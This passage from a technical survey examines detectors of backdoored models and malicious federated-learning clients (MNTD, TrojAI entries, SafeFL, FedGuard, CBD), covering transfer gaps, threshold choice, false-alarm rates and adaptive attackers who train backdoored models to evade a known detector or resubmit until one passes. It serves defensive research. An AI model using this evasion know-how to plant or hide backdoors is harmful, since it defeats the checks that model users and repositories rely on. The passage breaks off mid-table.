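- With 10 malicious clients, the mean is 1.8 and the standard deviation is 1.6. The threshold is exactly 5, so the server catches none of them.

Cantelli's inequality, which the paper uses to justify the threshold, implies that no more than a fifth of the clients can ever exceed that threshold. FedNIA assumes only that most clients are honest, but this rule can't remove all the attackers once they make up 20% of the clients, the highest share tested. A smaller multiple of the standard deviation would catch more attackers but reject more honest clients.

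### Missing classes and missing triggers

A generator can't represent categories missing from its training data. If a client has only ones and sevens, its decoder hasn't learned to draw a three, so a server that uses every decoder to generate every digit will get some meaningless images. Honest clients' classifiers will fail on those images. GuardFed's copula has a similar limit. It draws each column's values from the 1% sample of real data, so a rare category missing from that sample will never appear in the synthetic records.

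SafeFL's results suggest that a test set doesn't always have to cover every class. Its test set for Tiny-ImageNet had only 100 artificial examples for 200 classes, yet the cluster rule still classified at least 94% of clients correctly in the tests above. The rule also scored between 96% and 99% on CIFAR-10 when each client had only three of the ten classes. With one or two classes per client, the shared model failed to learn even without attackers, so the rule couldn't be meaningfully tested.

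The amount of data still mattered. Under the mixed Trim and DBA attack, increasing the number of artificial examples from 10 to 150 raised the cluster rule's accuracy from 72%, which is hardly better than accepting everyone, to 98%. Using more saved models, up to about 25, to create the examples also helped.

None of these generators is designed to reproduce the attacker's trigger, so a test on their data should miss a well-made backdoor. SafeFL probably caught the Scaling attack because the enlarged updates damaged the models in other ways. A malicious client that sent smaller updates over more rounds might do much less of this damage. Training shadow models on generated data would in principle avoid the problem of the missing trigger, because the defender could add triggers to the data and train the meta-classifier on the resulting backdoored models.

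### Generators that learn from the attacker

PDGAN uses the shared model to guide its generator, so a poisoned shared model can spoil the test data. Wang and colleagues showed this risk in GAN-Filter, a similar system whose server-side conditional GAN also learns from the shared model. With one malicious client out of ten, GAN-Filter kept accuracy on MNIST at 94% or 95% under two attacks. Under a third attack, in which fake clients steer the shared model towards a bad one, accuracy was 9.6%, the same as with plain averaging.

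They blame the failure on GAN-Filter's reliance on an unpoisoned shared model. That can't fully explain it, because the attack began in round 20, when the shared model was still clean and the generator should have been working. The explanation better fits attacks that began in the first round, which also severely damaged GAN-Filter.

SafeFL tries to avoid the problem by clustering the clients' models in the early rounds, before it creates its artificial examples. Its results depend heavily on this clustering. In its developers' tests, replacing the algorithm used here but not the one used for later clustering lowered accuracy under the five attacks from 96–100% to 72–83%, probably because more poisoned models got into the saved history. SafeFL creates its examples only once, so a mistake at this stage affects every later round.

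FedFG faces the problem in every round because the server averages all the clients' generators before checking any of them. The server gives less weight to clients whose classifiers had low accuracy in the previous round, but a client that behaved well until then still has full influence. When attacks began in the first round, FedFG failed in one tested setting, where digits were unevenly distributed and 30% of clients reversed their updates, but remained accurate in the others.

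A malicious client can also send a bad decoder on purpose. Suppose FedGuard's server asks each decoder for the same number of images of each digit, and 30% of the clients are malicious. Their classifiers label sevens as ones, and their decoders draw a seven when the server asks for a one. These mislabeled sevens make up 3% of the test set, and honest classifiers are marked wrong for recognizing them as sevens. The malicious classifiers still fail on the honest decoders' sevens, which make up 7%. The bad decoders therefore narrow the accuracy gap between honest and malicious clients from 10 percentage points to at most 7, or to 4 if they also avoid drawing real sevens when the server asks for a seven. That may be enough to hide the attackers if non-IID data already make honest clients' accuracy vary by several points.

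Clients can corrupt a jointly trained generator in much the same way. *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (2026) shows that when clients mislabel their data, they bias what a shared conditional GAN produces for each class. The common design it examines is especially sensitive to mislabeling because the discriminator evaluates each image together with its label.

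### What the generated data give away

Generated data are supposed to protect privacy by replacing real data, but a good generator may reveal a lot about its training data. A decoder trained on one person's handwriting can generate new samples in that handwriting. If FedGuard's clients are individual people, the server may learn more about them from their decoders than from their classifiers.

FedFG reduces this risk by keeping the extractor on the client. Wang and colleagues ran two attacks to reconstruct training images from what a client sends. With plain averaging, the reconstructions stayed close to the originals, while with FedFG they were almost pure noise. The tests didn't examine what the server could learn by sampling a client's generator, such as which classes the client has. *A Systematic Review of Federated Generative Models* (Vedadi Gargary and De Cristofaro, 2024) covers nearly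 100 papers and concludes that privacy and integrity remain unsolved problems for federated generators that handle tabular data or don't use GANs.

SafeFL collects nothing extra from clients, but its developers acknowledge that storing many shared models and generating data from them may expose private information. They suggest that clients add random noise to their models before sending them. At the noise level for which they give figures, this lowered the accuracy of plain averaging on CIFAR-10 from 85% to 70%. They report that SafeFL stays close to its noise-free accuracy. That would be surprising at this noise level, because SafeFL averages equally noisy models.

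FedNIA's noise reveals nothing about anyone's data, but the method still can't run under secure aggregation.

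## What is lost when the detector meets real models and clients

Whether the source data are public or synthetic, the defender trains the detector on shadow models they built and then applies it to models someone else built. Let P be the distribution of the shadow models and Q the distribution of the target models. The transfer gap is the detector's AUC on P minus its AUC on Q.

A defender can estimate AUC(P) by testing the detector on shadow models held back from training. Estimating AUC(Q) requires labelled target models, which defenders don't have, so researchers build stand-ins for Q. They usually change one feature of the models at a time, such as the data, the architecture, the attack or the length of training. The loss from several changes at once need not equal the sum of the losses from each. A detector may work under each change alone and still fail when several are combined, as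 they would be in a model from an unknown source.

### Substitute data

Xu and colleagues measured how much worse MNTD performs when the defender has no data from the target model's data distribution. For handwritten digits, they replaced the defender's MNIST images with the 7,291 lower-resolution training images in USPS, which they enlarged to fit. For photographs, they hand-picked ten of TinyImageNet's 200 classes to match those in CIFAR-10 and shrank the images.

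Shadow models trained on USPS classified 82% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 95% for those trained on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the shadow models' accuracy fell from 39% to 34%. The table gives MNTD's AUC on the same target models in each case.

| Target models | Shadow models from the same benchmark | Shadow models from substitute data |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, patch trigger | 0.998 | 0.988 |
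| Digits, blended trigger | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Photographs, patch trigger | 0.920 | 0.834 |
| Photographs, blended trigger | 0.955 | 0.938 |

The detector performed almost as well on digits as before. On photographs with patch triggers, it ranked 17% of clean-poisoned pairs in the wrong order, twice as many as before.

Both substitutes closely resemble the originals and show the same ten categories, which the defender needs because MNTD compares outputs class by class. The substitutes may also have been larger. Ten TinyImageNet classes contain 5,000 training images, five times as many as the defender's CIFAR-10 sample, and the extra images could have made the drop in detection performance look smaller. The experiment supports using one public digit dataset in place of another, but it is much weaker evidence for substituting public data for a hospital's scans, because the nearest public dataset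 might show a different organ.

### Unfamiliar architectures

Xu and colleagues tested the detector on unfamiliar architectures, using networks that tell dogs from cats. They trained it on 64 shadow models of each of five architectures and tested it on a sixth. The AUC on the held-out architecture ranged from 0.81 for ResNet-18 to 0.90 for DenseNet-121. Each figure comes from only 16 clean and 16 poisoned targets, which gives a standard error of about 0.07. The differences between architectures may therefore be due to chance.

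These scores are well below MNTD's average of 0.97 in its main test. The unfamiliar architecture is one possible reason, but the task was also harder and the shadow set much smaller. The experiment has no result for dog-and-cat networks whose architecture was in the shadow set, so we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the architecture. Yang and colleagues later re-tested MNTD on both familiar and unfamiliar architectures, and it generally did worse on the unfamiliar ones.

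Linear weight classification is more limited because it can only score models with the same architecture as the example models it was trained on.

### Attacks missing from the shadow set

MNTD's small triggers covered at most 5×5 pixels, and its backdoors always sent triggered inputs to one class. Xu and colleagues tested it on attacks that broke these rules, generally with 256 poisoned models for each:

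- Five new trigger shapes changed many more pixels than the patches in the shadow set.
- An all-to-all backdoor moved every triggered input to the next class, so that a 3 became a 4.
- In a parameter attack, the attacker starts from a finished model and has no training data. The attacker computes a trigger, reconstructs plausible inputs from the model, and retrains it on them.
- In a latent attack, the backdoor stays inactive until a user fine-tunes the model for a task of their own.

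| Attack on the target models | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, as in the shadow set | 0.998 | 0.920 |
| Apple shape | 0.967 | 0.894 |
| Heart shape | 0.990 | 0.938 |
| Marks in the corners | 0.987 | 0.931 |
| Diagonal | 0.998 | 0.976 |
| Watermark | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| All-to-all | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| Parameter attack | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Latent attack | 0.991 | 0.928 |

On photographs, MNTD detected seven of the eight new attacks better than it detected the familiar patch. The poisoned shadow models clearly helped, even though none of them contained these attacks. The one-class version, which trains only on clean models, did no better than guessing against the parameter attack on either task.

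Part of this success may come from the choice of attacks. A larger trigger probably affects the network more, so the new shapes may have been easier to detect. The parameter attack adds a round of retraining to a finished model, so the poisoned targets had probably trained for longer than the clean ones. Longer training alone tends to raise MNTD's scores, so a fairer test would retrain the clean targets for just as long.

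Huster and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on linear weight classification, using their 400 clothing classifiers. Some of the poisoned models responded to a checkerboard that changed few pixels, and the others to a faint watermark. The team trained the detector on one trigger and tested it on the other, and split the clean models evenly between training and testing.

| Architecture | Trigger in training | Trigger in testing | AUC, unsorted weights | AUC, sorted weights |
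|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

With sorted weights, the detector transferred well to a different trigger in three of the four cases. With unsorted weights, it did poorly even when the triggers matched, because these networks started from random weights, so its low scores are weak evidence of how much changing the trigger matters. The two triggers look very different but apparently change the overall distribution of the weights in similar ways. However, the dataset, training procedure and architecture stayed the same, and the backdoors worked every time.

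### Backdoors that work only some of the time

Test sets usually contain only backdoors that work reliably, because the people who build the sets discard the rest. An attacker who can try a trigger many times may accept a less reliable backdoor. Reese and colleagues therefore ran TrojAI's detectors on models that the organisers had left out of two rounds.

In the question-answering round of August 2023, a poisoned model qualified only if it scored above 0.75 on triggered questions, where 1 means it always gave the attacker's answer. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. The detectors still found the rejected models, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05 across all submissions.

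The language-model round of April 2024 went differently. Reese and colleagues found 12 rejected models in which every trigger worked less than 95% of the time, and tested four teams' best detectors on them. All four detectors had an AUC of 1.00 on the official test set, but their results on these weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop from an AUC of 1.00 to near guessing.

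The question-answering result is encouraging for anyone who wants to detect any kind of tampering, but it suggests that these detectors, like Lelle's norms, may respond to contradictory training examples rather than to a working backdoor.

### Training length

When Qiu and colleagues re-tested MNTD, training the clean targets for longer reduced it to guessing, and no other change has damaged it more. Cutting the training of the poisoned targets from four epochs to one lowered the AUC for blended triggers to 0.65. Any change that trained the clean models more or the poisoned models less, including changes in batch size and the amount of data, made the two groups' scores harder to tell apart.

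They then trained 40 larger networks (VGG11) until accuracy stopped improving, as the publisher of a useful model would. They poisoned half of the networks.

| Epochs for clean models | Epochs for poisoned models | Median clean score | Median poisoned score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 46.8 | 45.2 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 50 | 82.9 | 45.2 | 0.13 |

An AUC of 0.13 means the detector ranked 87% of the pairs backwards, which is much worse than guessing. Its scores reflected how long the models had been trained. The extra 50 epochs raised the clean models' accuracy only from 80.0% to 80.7%, so a defender couldn't have spotted the extra training by testing the models on ordinary images.

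The new architecture may explain part of this result, but not all of it, since longer training alone had already reduced MNTD to guessing.

### Several changes at once

In TrojAI's round 13, both the triggers and the distribution of models changed between training and testing. Huster and colleagues entered seven versions of linear weight classification, with and without sorting, and all scored between 0.51 and 0.56. The same method had worked when only the trigger changed.

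More example models can help if they resemble the targets, as they did when Huster and colleagues added the released test models in round 9. A real defender usually can't do this, because it requires labelled models from the same source as the targets.

Reese and colleagues tested transfer more broadly by running detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two. They present the results as cross-entropy heat maps and describe them in words. The table summarises their description of one team, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, whose detectors became more general over time.

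| Round the detectors were built for | On August 2020 models | On December 2020 models | On February 2021 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Good | Slight success | Poor |
| December 2020 | Good for several detectors | Good | Poor |
| February 2021 | Good for some detectors | Fair for some detectors | Good |

Other teams' detectors were more specialised. One team's entries for December 2020 did well on that round and poorly on the other two.

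Reese and colleagues count the detectors' growing generality as a success for the programme, but all the good results on other rounds were on earlier ones. By February 2021, a team could have trained on the labelled models from the two previous rounds, so success on those rounds doesn't require a detector to handle anything new. A defender needs a detector that works on next year's models, and the detectors transferred poorly to later rounds.

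Some detectors also failed to generalise within a round. Reese and colleagues compared scores on three sets of models from February 2021: the ones teams could train on, the test set used for the public leaderboard, and a set the organisers held back. Three early entries from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers did very well on the training models but poorly on the other two sets. The team's next entry did worse on the training models but much better on the other two sets, and it met the programme's target for the round.

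A defender can catch this kind of overfitting by setting aside some shadow models for testing. This estimates AUC(P) correctly but does not show that Q differs from P. The teams' scores on the leaderboard's test set were not much better than on the held-back set, so they had not tuned their detectors to the leaderboard through repeated entries.

### Clean models that look poisoned

The transfer gap also depends on the clean models in Q. If some of them have features that the detector associates with poisoning, false alarms rise even if it detects every attack.

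Reese and colleagues took each team's best detector in TrojAI's first 12 rounds and looked for clean models that at least half of the teams misjudged. They found 126 among 1,730 clean test models, or 7%. The share was 14% in rounds 1 and 5, but 1% in round 11. Since the teams used different methods, these models probably had something in common that made them look poisoned.

To find out what the misjudged models had in common, the analysts compared their settings with those of 10,000 random groups of clean models. In several rounds, the misjudged models had received stronger adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist inputs altered to fool it. In round 5, half of them were trained on the same dataset of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in that round. Neither pattern held in every round, and many models with the same settings were judged correctly.

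The result on the grocery reviews has two possible explanations. Models trained on the dataset may learn an exploitable shortcut, such as relying on one word. Or the dataset may differ so much from the others that detectors can't recognize a clean model trained on it. The second would be a transfer gap caused by data, and it could affect any publisher with an unusual but harmless dataset.

Reese and colleagues tested the idea of natural weaknesses on the traffic-sign models of round 11. They ran the same search on clean and poisoned models, looking for patches that would make each model mistake one sign for another. A large patch in the corner of the image fooled both groups, probably because the models treated it as the main sign. Smaller patches on the sign itself were less reliable, and the most successful of these on poisoned models were often rediscoveries of the attacker's own trigger.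 After the analysts removed those cases, patches worked about equally well on clean and poisoned models, and less reliably than planted triggers.

The patch study concludes that natural weaknesses did not distort the programme's results. This seems right for round 11, but the detectors raised hardly any false alarms in that round. At least half of the teams misjudged only one of its 108 clean models, compared with 36 of 252 in round 5. The study therefore can't rule out natural weaknesses as a cause of false alarms in the rounds where false alarms were common.

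The analysts also propose a way to measure such weaknesses. Suppose a model makes errors on m of n images that have some irrelevant feature, and on m′ of n′ images without it. Within one class of object, they compute

S = (m/n − m′/n′) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/n′))

where p is the error rate over both groups together. S is the difference in error rates divided by the amount of difference that chance would typically produce. In a classifier of satellite photographs, S was −14.3 for military sites when the feature was a time between 8 and 9 in the morning, far beyond what chance would produce. Reese and colleagues suggest checking whether models with extreme values of S cause more false alarms, but they leave this to future work.

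There is less evidence for language models. The programme's study of natural backdoors in these models measured how much attention deliberately poisoned models give to their triggers, but did not run detectors on models with natural flaws.

### Where to put the threshold

A detector can rank models almost perfectly and still misjudge about half of them if its threshold is wrong. The published MNTD code flags every test model that scores above the median. This works when half of the test models are poisoned, as in the original experiments. If only 10 of 1,000 models are poisoned, the median rule flags about 500, at least 490 of which are clean.

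Qiu and colleagues tried using the median score of the shadow models as the threshold, which a defender could set in advance. They trained five meta-classifiers for each task and tested them on equal numbers of clean and poisoned targets. The table gives the results for patch triggers.

| Meta-classifier | Digits: threshold | Digits: median target score | Photographs: threshold | Photographs: median target score |
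|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.69 | 15.70 | −2.64 | 2.98 |
| 2 | −0.80 | 6.93 | −0.24 | 3.14 |
| 3 | −0.36 | 8.33 | 0.03 | 8.09 |
| 4 | −3.46 | 5.60 | −2.90 | 8.57 |
| 5 | −4.39 | 1.60 | −3.26 | 7.64 |

In every case, the typical target scored above the threshold. Accuracy was between 50% and 52%.

These figures imply that the detectors flagged most of the clean models. With equal numbers of clean and poisoned targets, a detector with 50% accuracy flags the same share of each group. That share is at least half, because the median target is above the threshold. On digits, it must be close to 100%, because MNTD ranks those models almost perfectly and so can flag equal shares only by flagging almost everything or almost nothing.

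A defender who has n trusted clean models from the same source as the target can recalibrate the detector by setting its threshold at their highest score. A new clean model from that source is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is 1/(n + 1). The false-alarm rate is therefore 5% with 19 trusted models and 1% with 99, whatever scale the detector uses.

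Recalibration depends heavily on the clean models coming from the same source. In Qiu and colleagues' VGG11 test, clean models had a median score of 47 after 50 epochs and 83 after 100, so a threshold set with the first group would probably reject most of the second. Recalibration also can't fix a detector that ranks models badly. With an AUC of 0.13, any threshold that accepts most of the clean models would miss nearly all the poisoned ones.

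### When almost every model is clean

Even a well-placed threshold produces mostly false alarms if poisoned models are rare. Let π be the share of models that are poisoned, t the share of those that the detector catches, and r the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. The share of flagged models that are really poisoned is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)r)

The table works this out for 1,000 models with t = 90% and r = 5%.

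| Poisoned models | Caught | False alarms | Share of flagged models that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.9 | about 50 | 2% |

Most published tests resemble the top row because about half of their models are poisoned. Public repositories are probably closer to the bottom row, since TrojAI's detectors have found no coordinated attack in them.

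The detector would still be useful with 10 poisoned models in 1,000. Of the roughly 940 models that pass, only one is poisoned, so a model that passes is about nine times less likely to be poisoned than one chosen at random. But the detector also flags 50 clean models, and their publishers need some way to show that the models are clean. A second test for the trigger itself could clear many of them.

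For half of the flagged models to be poisoned, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.9%. To be 95% confident that a detector's rate is below that, a defender would have to test it on about 330 clean models with no false alarms. No test set in the first 12 TrojAI rounds had more than 252 clean models. Voting among detectors wouldn't bring the rate down to 0.9% if they all make the same mistakes. For 7% of TrojAI's clean models, at least half of the teams were wrong. At that rate, voting would raise about 72 false alarms in a repository with 990 clean models.

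### Honest clients with unusual data

For a federated server, Q is the distribution of updates from real clients, and non-IID data make these updates vary for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Researchers control this variation when they divide a benchmark among simulated clients. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, which introduced SafeFL, uses a common method that splits the clients into as many groups as there are classes. An image of class g goes to a client in group g with probability q, and otherwise to a random client in another group. With ten classes, q = 0.1 spreads the data evenly. The paper uses q = 0.5, so about half of each client's images belong to one class.

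FEMNIST needs no artificial split because each client holds one person's handwriting. The table gives the share of honest clients that each detector rejected when there were no attackers.

| Detector | MNIST, q = 0.5 | CIFAR-10, q = 0.5 | FEMNIST, by writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 43% | 43% | 39% |
| FLDetector | 48% | 35% | 37% |
| FLTrust | 23% | 18% | 11% |
| FreqFed | 16% | 19% | 12% |
| FedREDefense | 7% | 22% | 9% |
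| BackdoorIndicator | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| DeepSight | 3% | 0% | 7% |
| SafeFL, cluster rule | 0% | 0% | 0% |

SafeFL's developers ran these tests, so the comparison may favour their system. Even so, two published defences, FLAME and FLDetector, rejected more than a third of the clients on all three datasets when nobody was attacking.

Tests that always include attackers can hide this problem. On CIFAR-10, FLDetector rejected 35% of honest clients when there were no attackers, but classified every client correctly when 30% of them sent enlarged backdoored updates. This may be because a detector separates obvious attackers from the rest when they are present, and separates honest clients from one another when they are not. Most rounds in a real system may have no attackers, so results without attacks matter at least as much as results with them.

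The detectors mostly had no more trouble with natural differences between people, as in FEMNIST, than with the artificial split of MNIST. Six of the eight rejected no more honest clients on FEMNIST than on MNIST, and DeepSight and FedREDefense rejected only slightly more. The two tasks differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't directly measure the effect of non-IID data. With a more extreme split, in which each client had only one or two CIFAR-10 classes, the shared model itself failed to learn.

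The averages also don't show which clients are rejected. DeepSight's 7% on FEMNIST is about 21 of 300 writers in each round, and they may be the same 21 every time. SafeFL excludes a client only for the current round, partly because a permanent ban could remove honest clients, but this doesn't help a client whose data are always unusual.

All the client detectors described so far were tested on simulated clients. FEMNIST's handwriting comes from real people, but the 300 simulated writers took part in every round with data that never changed. Real phones drop out of training, and their owners' habits change over the months. Some of the tests, including that of Li and colleagues' autoencoder, also avoid the problem of substitute data by using data from the clients' own benchmark. Nobody has yet reported how many honest users such a detector would reject in a deployed system. An operator could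 measure this without an attack by running the detector alongside ordinary training, letting every update through, and counting how often it would have rejected each client.

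## Attackers who know about the detector

The transfer tests used attacks that were new to the detectors but not designed to evade any particular one. An adaptive attacker knows how the detector works and designs the poisoned model to evade it. The attacker's chances depend heavily on whether they must finalize the model before or after the defender finalizes the detector.

### Who commits first

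If a repository publishes its detector, including the meta-classifier's weights and the tuned queries, an attacker can test backdoored models privately and upload only one that passes. A high AUC offers little protection against this, because it measures performance on typical poisoned models and the attacker can choose an unusual one that the detector misses.

The attacker's task is harder if the repository publishes only its method and draws part of the detector at random after the upload. Let θ stand for the random part, s(f, θ) for the score of a model f, and τ for the threshold. The chance of catching f is then

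P(s(f, θ) > τ)

over all the values of θ that the defender might draw. The attacker has to commit to one model that keeps this chance low without knowing θ.

An attacker can learn most of how a detector was built, because researchers publish their methods and often their code, and the attacker can download the same public source data and train a similar shadow set. The attacker can also keep submitting models until one passes. If a detector catches 90% of backdoored models, and its verdicts on different models are independent, someone who uploads 20 backdoored models has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. A repository therefore needs to limit how often people can resubmit after a rejection.

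In each round of federated learning, the attacker receives a new shared model, which may reveal whether the last poisoned update was accepted. An attacker who is caught can also try again in the next round if the system, like SafeFL, ignores suspicious clients only for the current round.

### MNTD with a random meta-classifier

In one test of MNTD, Xu and colleagues assumed the attacker knew everything about the detector, including its weights and queries, and trained backdoored models to score low on it. These models always evaded detection, with a negligible loss of accuracy and attack success rate. Keeping the weights secret would stop this attack unless they leaked.

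Their second version, MNTD-robust, makes the attacker commit first:

1. After receiving the target model, the defender draws the meta-classifier's weights θ₀ from a normal distribution and leaves them untrained.
2. The defender tunes only the queries X on the shadow models, to minimise Σᵢ L(g(F(fᵢ); θ₀), bᵢ). This is the same loss as before, but with θ₀ fixed.
3. The defender runs the target on the finished queries and passes the outputs to the random meta-classifier.

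An untrained classifier can detect poisoned models, probably because the ten queries for handwritten digits contain 7,840 adjustable pixels, enough to find images on which even an arbitrary function of the outputs separates clean models from poisoned ones. A different θ₀ leads to different queries, so a model trained to look clean on the attacker's queries may still look poisoned on the defender's.

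To test this, Xu and colleagues had the attacker draw a random meta-classifier, tune queries for it, and train backdoored models to evade it. They then checked those models with a separately drawn meta-classifier. The table gives the AUC.

| Task and trigger | Ordinary MNTD, no adaptive attack | MNTD-robust, no adaptive attack | MNTD-robust, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, patch | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
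| Digits, blended | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Photographs, patch | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Photographs, blended | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Spoken commands, patch | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Spoken commands, blended | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Electricity records, patch | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Electricity records, blended | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Film reviews, phrase | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

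Randomness turns a detector that failed completely into a fairly good one. The attack still raised the share of clean-poisoned pairs ranked in the wrong order from about 4% to 11%. Xu and colleagues write that adaptive attacks sometimes made detection easier, but all nine of MNTD-robust's scores fell. They may mean that two of its scores under attack are higher than those of ordinary MNTD without an attack.

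Without an adaptive attack, the random version lowers AUC by about one point on average. AUC falls substantially on blended photographs but rises on film reviews.

The defender also loses some speed. The defender can reuse the shadow models, but each new draw of θ₀ requires another round of tuning. If that takes about as long as training the ordinary meta-classifier, drawing again for every model would be slower than running Neural Cleanse. Xu and colleagues suggest using one draw for a batch of models, which is safe as long as the attacker doesn't learn θ₀ before submitting a model.

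Each new random draw of the meta-classifier probably also needs a new threshold. Qiu and colleagues' five ordinary meta-classifiers scored the same targets very differently, and there is no reason to expect randomly drawn ones to agree better.

The attacker prepared for only one possible draw, and a more thorough attacker would prepare for many, so the average of 0.89 is not a worst case. All the draws use the same shadow models, so their queries may pick up some of the same traces, and a backdoored model without those traces could pass under most draws. Preparing for a single draw lowered every score, which suggests that evasion carries over to other draws to some extent. The target models were also the small networks from MNTD's original test, not the longer-trained ones on which MNTD failed even without evasion.

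### SafeFL's adaptive test

SafeFL, which tests clients on artificial examples made from the history of the shared model, was also tested against an adaptive attack. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* defines an attacker with full knowledge as one who sees every client's model and knows how the server combines them. The table gives the share of clients that each detector classified correctly under the adaptive attack. As before, a detector that accepted every client would score 70%.

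| Detector | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | FEMNIST | STL-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 77% | 75% | 70% | 80% | 77% |
| FLDetector | 85% | 78% | 83% | 82% | 75% |
| FLTrust | 70% | 70% | 75% | 79% | 71% |
| DeepSight | 77% | 75% | 72% | 75% | 81% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 71% | 89% | 80% | 67% | 75% |
| FreqFed | 82% | 87% | 73% | 80% | 77% |
| FedREDefense | 85% | 95% | 79% | 75% | 70% |
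| SafeFL, cluster rule | 95% | 97% | 94% | 96% | 95% |

With the error columns switched back as before, SafeFL's cluster rule missed at most 3% of the attackers and rejected 4% to 9% of honest clients. It was still 92% accurate on CIFAR-10 when each client had only three of the ten classes. The attack did serious harm under other defences. With the coordinate-wise median, the shared model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 21%.

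These are good results, but the attacker may not have been fully adaptive. The attack comes from a 2021 paper, four years before SafeFL, and the definition of full knowledge doesn't mention SafeFL's artificial examples. A harder test would give the attacker those examples or a similar set. The server can keep its own set secret, but it makes the examples from shared models that every client has received, so an attacker may be able to make a similar set.

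The attack was also untargeted, so the test doesn't show how SafeFL would do against an adaptive backdoor, which should be harder for it to detect.

### Hiding from weight analysis

Detectors that analyse a model's weights face the same problem. In their final report on the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues judge these detectors susceptible to attackers who deliberately change weight patterns. They expect attackers to spread backdoors over several layers or add changes that look like harmless anomalies. They suggest training detectors on evasive examples and combining weight analysis with trigger inversion.

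If a defender uses weight analysis as a quick first screen before the other method, an adaptive attacker has to evade only that screen. To make the attacker evade both, the defender has to run both on every model and investigate an alarm from either. If each wrongly flags 5% of clean models, and their mistakes are independent, the pair will flag nearly 10% of them. The defender also loses most of the time that the quick screen was meant to save.

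In TrojAI, stacking several detectors improved results on the test models, but the benefit varied on models the organisers had held back. Combinations of different teams' detectors did better than combinations from a single team, probably because detectors built in different ways make fewer of the same mistakes. That variety might also make a combination harder to evade, but Reese and colleagues acknowledge that the programme did only limited work on advanced attacks. They list adaptive triggers among the problems that future defences must solve.

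Linear classification of sorted weights did well on the evasive backdoors in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, which is somewhat encouraging. However, Huster and colleagues published that method two years later and trained it on labelled models from the challenge. The attackers had already chosen their backdoors and had not designed them to evade this detector.

### Certified detection

A defender can avoid depending on secrecy by proving that a detector will catch every attack of a certain kind, whatever the attacker knows. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) describes a certified backdoor detector for image classifiers that needs clean shadow models but no poisoned ones. The proof holds even if the attacker fully controls training.

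The detector measures how a model behaves when noise is added to its inputs. For a model with K classes:

1. Choose one image from each class that the model classifies correctly.
2. Make 1,024 copies of each image, add random noise with standard deviation σ to every copy, and record the share that the model assigns to each class.
3. Average these shares over the K images, and take the largest as the model's score.

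Suppose there are four classes and one image from each. In a clean model, 94% of each image's noisy copies stay in the correct class and 2% go to each of the others, so every class has an average share of 25%, the lowest possible score. In a backdoored model whose target is class 4, noise might push 40% of the copies of each of the other three images into class 4, while all copies of the class 4 image stay there. The average share of class 4 is then (3 × 0.4 + 1)/4 = 55%.

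This happens because a practical trigger should still work when an image is slightly blurred or noisy, so the model must assign a whole region around each triggered image to the attacker's class. If the trigger changes the image only a little, that region also covers many noisy versions of the original image.

Xiang and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, a method that ranks a new score among scores from known examples. The defender trains N clean shadow models with the target's architecture on a small clean dataset and scores them all. With N = 100 and a significance level of α = 0.05, the detector raises an alarm if the target scores higher than at least 95 of them. Poorly trained shadow models can have very high scores, so the defender may discard the m highest as outliers. With m = 20, the target has to score higher than only 76 of the 100.

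### What the guarantee covers

Let π measure how well the trigger withstands noise. It is the share of noisy triggered copies that the model assigns to the attacker's class, for the image where this share is lowest. Let Δ be the size of the largest change that the trigger makes to any of the K images, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With Φ for the cumulative distribution of a standard bell curve, the model must assign at least

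Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ)

of each original image's noisy copies to the attacker's class. If this is higher than the alarm threshold, the detector is certain to raise an alarm.

For example, if π = 0.95 and Δ equals σ, the bound is 74%, so any threshold below that guarantees detection. The bound drops to 23% if the trigger is fragile, with π = 0.6, and to almost zero if the trigger is robust but five times as large. The guarantee therefore covers triggers that are small and withstand noise. It also assumes a single trigger and a single target class.

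A defender doesn't know π or Δ for a real model, so a model that passes may still have a backdoor. A pass shows only that any single-trigger backdoor is too large or too fragile to meet the condition. An attacker can choose such a trigger, but the proof shows that the attacker's options are limited even if the defender publishes everything.

False alarms have a bound of their own. If β = m/N is the share of shadow scores that the defender discards, then with many shadow models the false-alarm rate is at most about

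α + (1 − α)β

The bound is 5% with no outliers removed and 24% with a fifth removed. It assumes that clean shadow models tend to score at least as high as clean target models. Xiang and colleagues found this on all four of their datasets, and they attribute it to the shadow models having less training data. MNTD's shadow models were also weaker than its targets, but there the difference pushed clean targets above the threshold. Here it should push them below, so weak shadow models should cause missed attacks instead of false alarms. A clean model from an unusual source could still violate the assumption.

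The table shows how many backdoored models the detector caught, and in brackets how many met the condition for guaranteed detection. There were 20 models for each combination of dataset and trigger.

| Dataset and trigger | No outliers removed | 20% removed |
|---|---|---|
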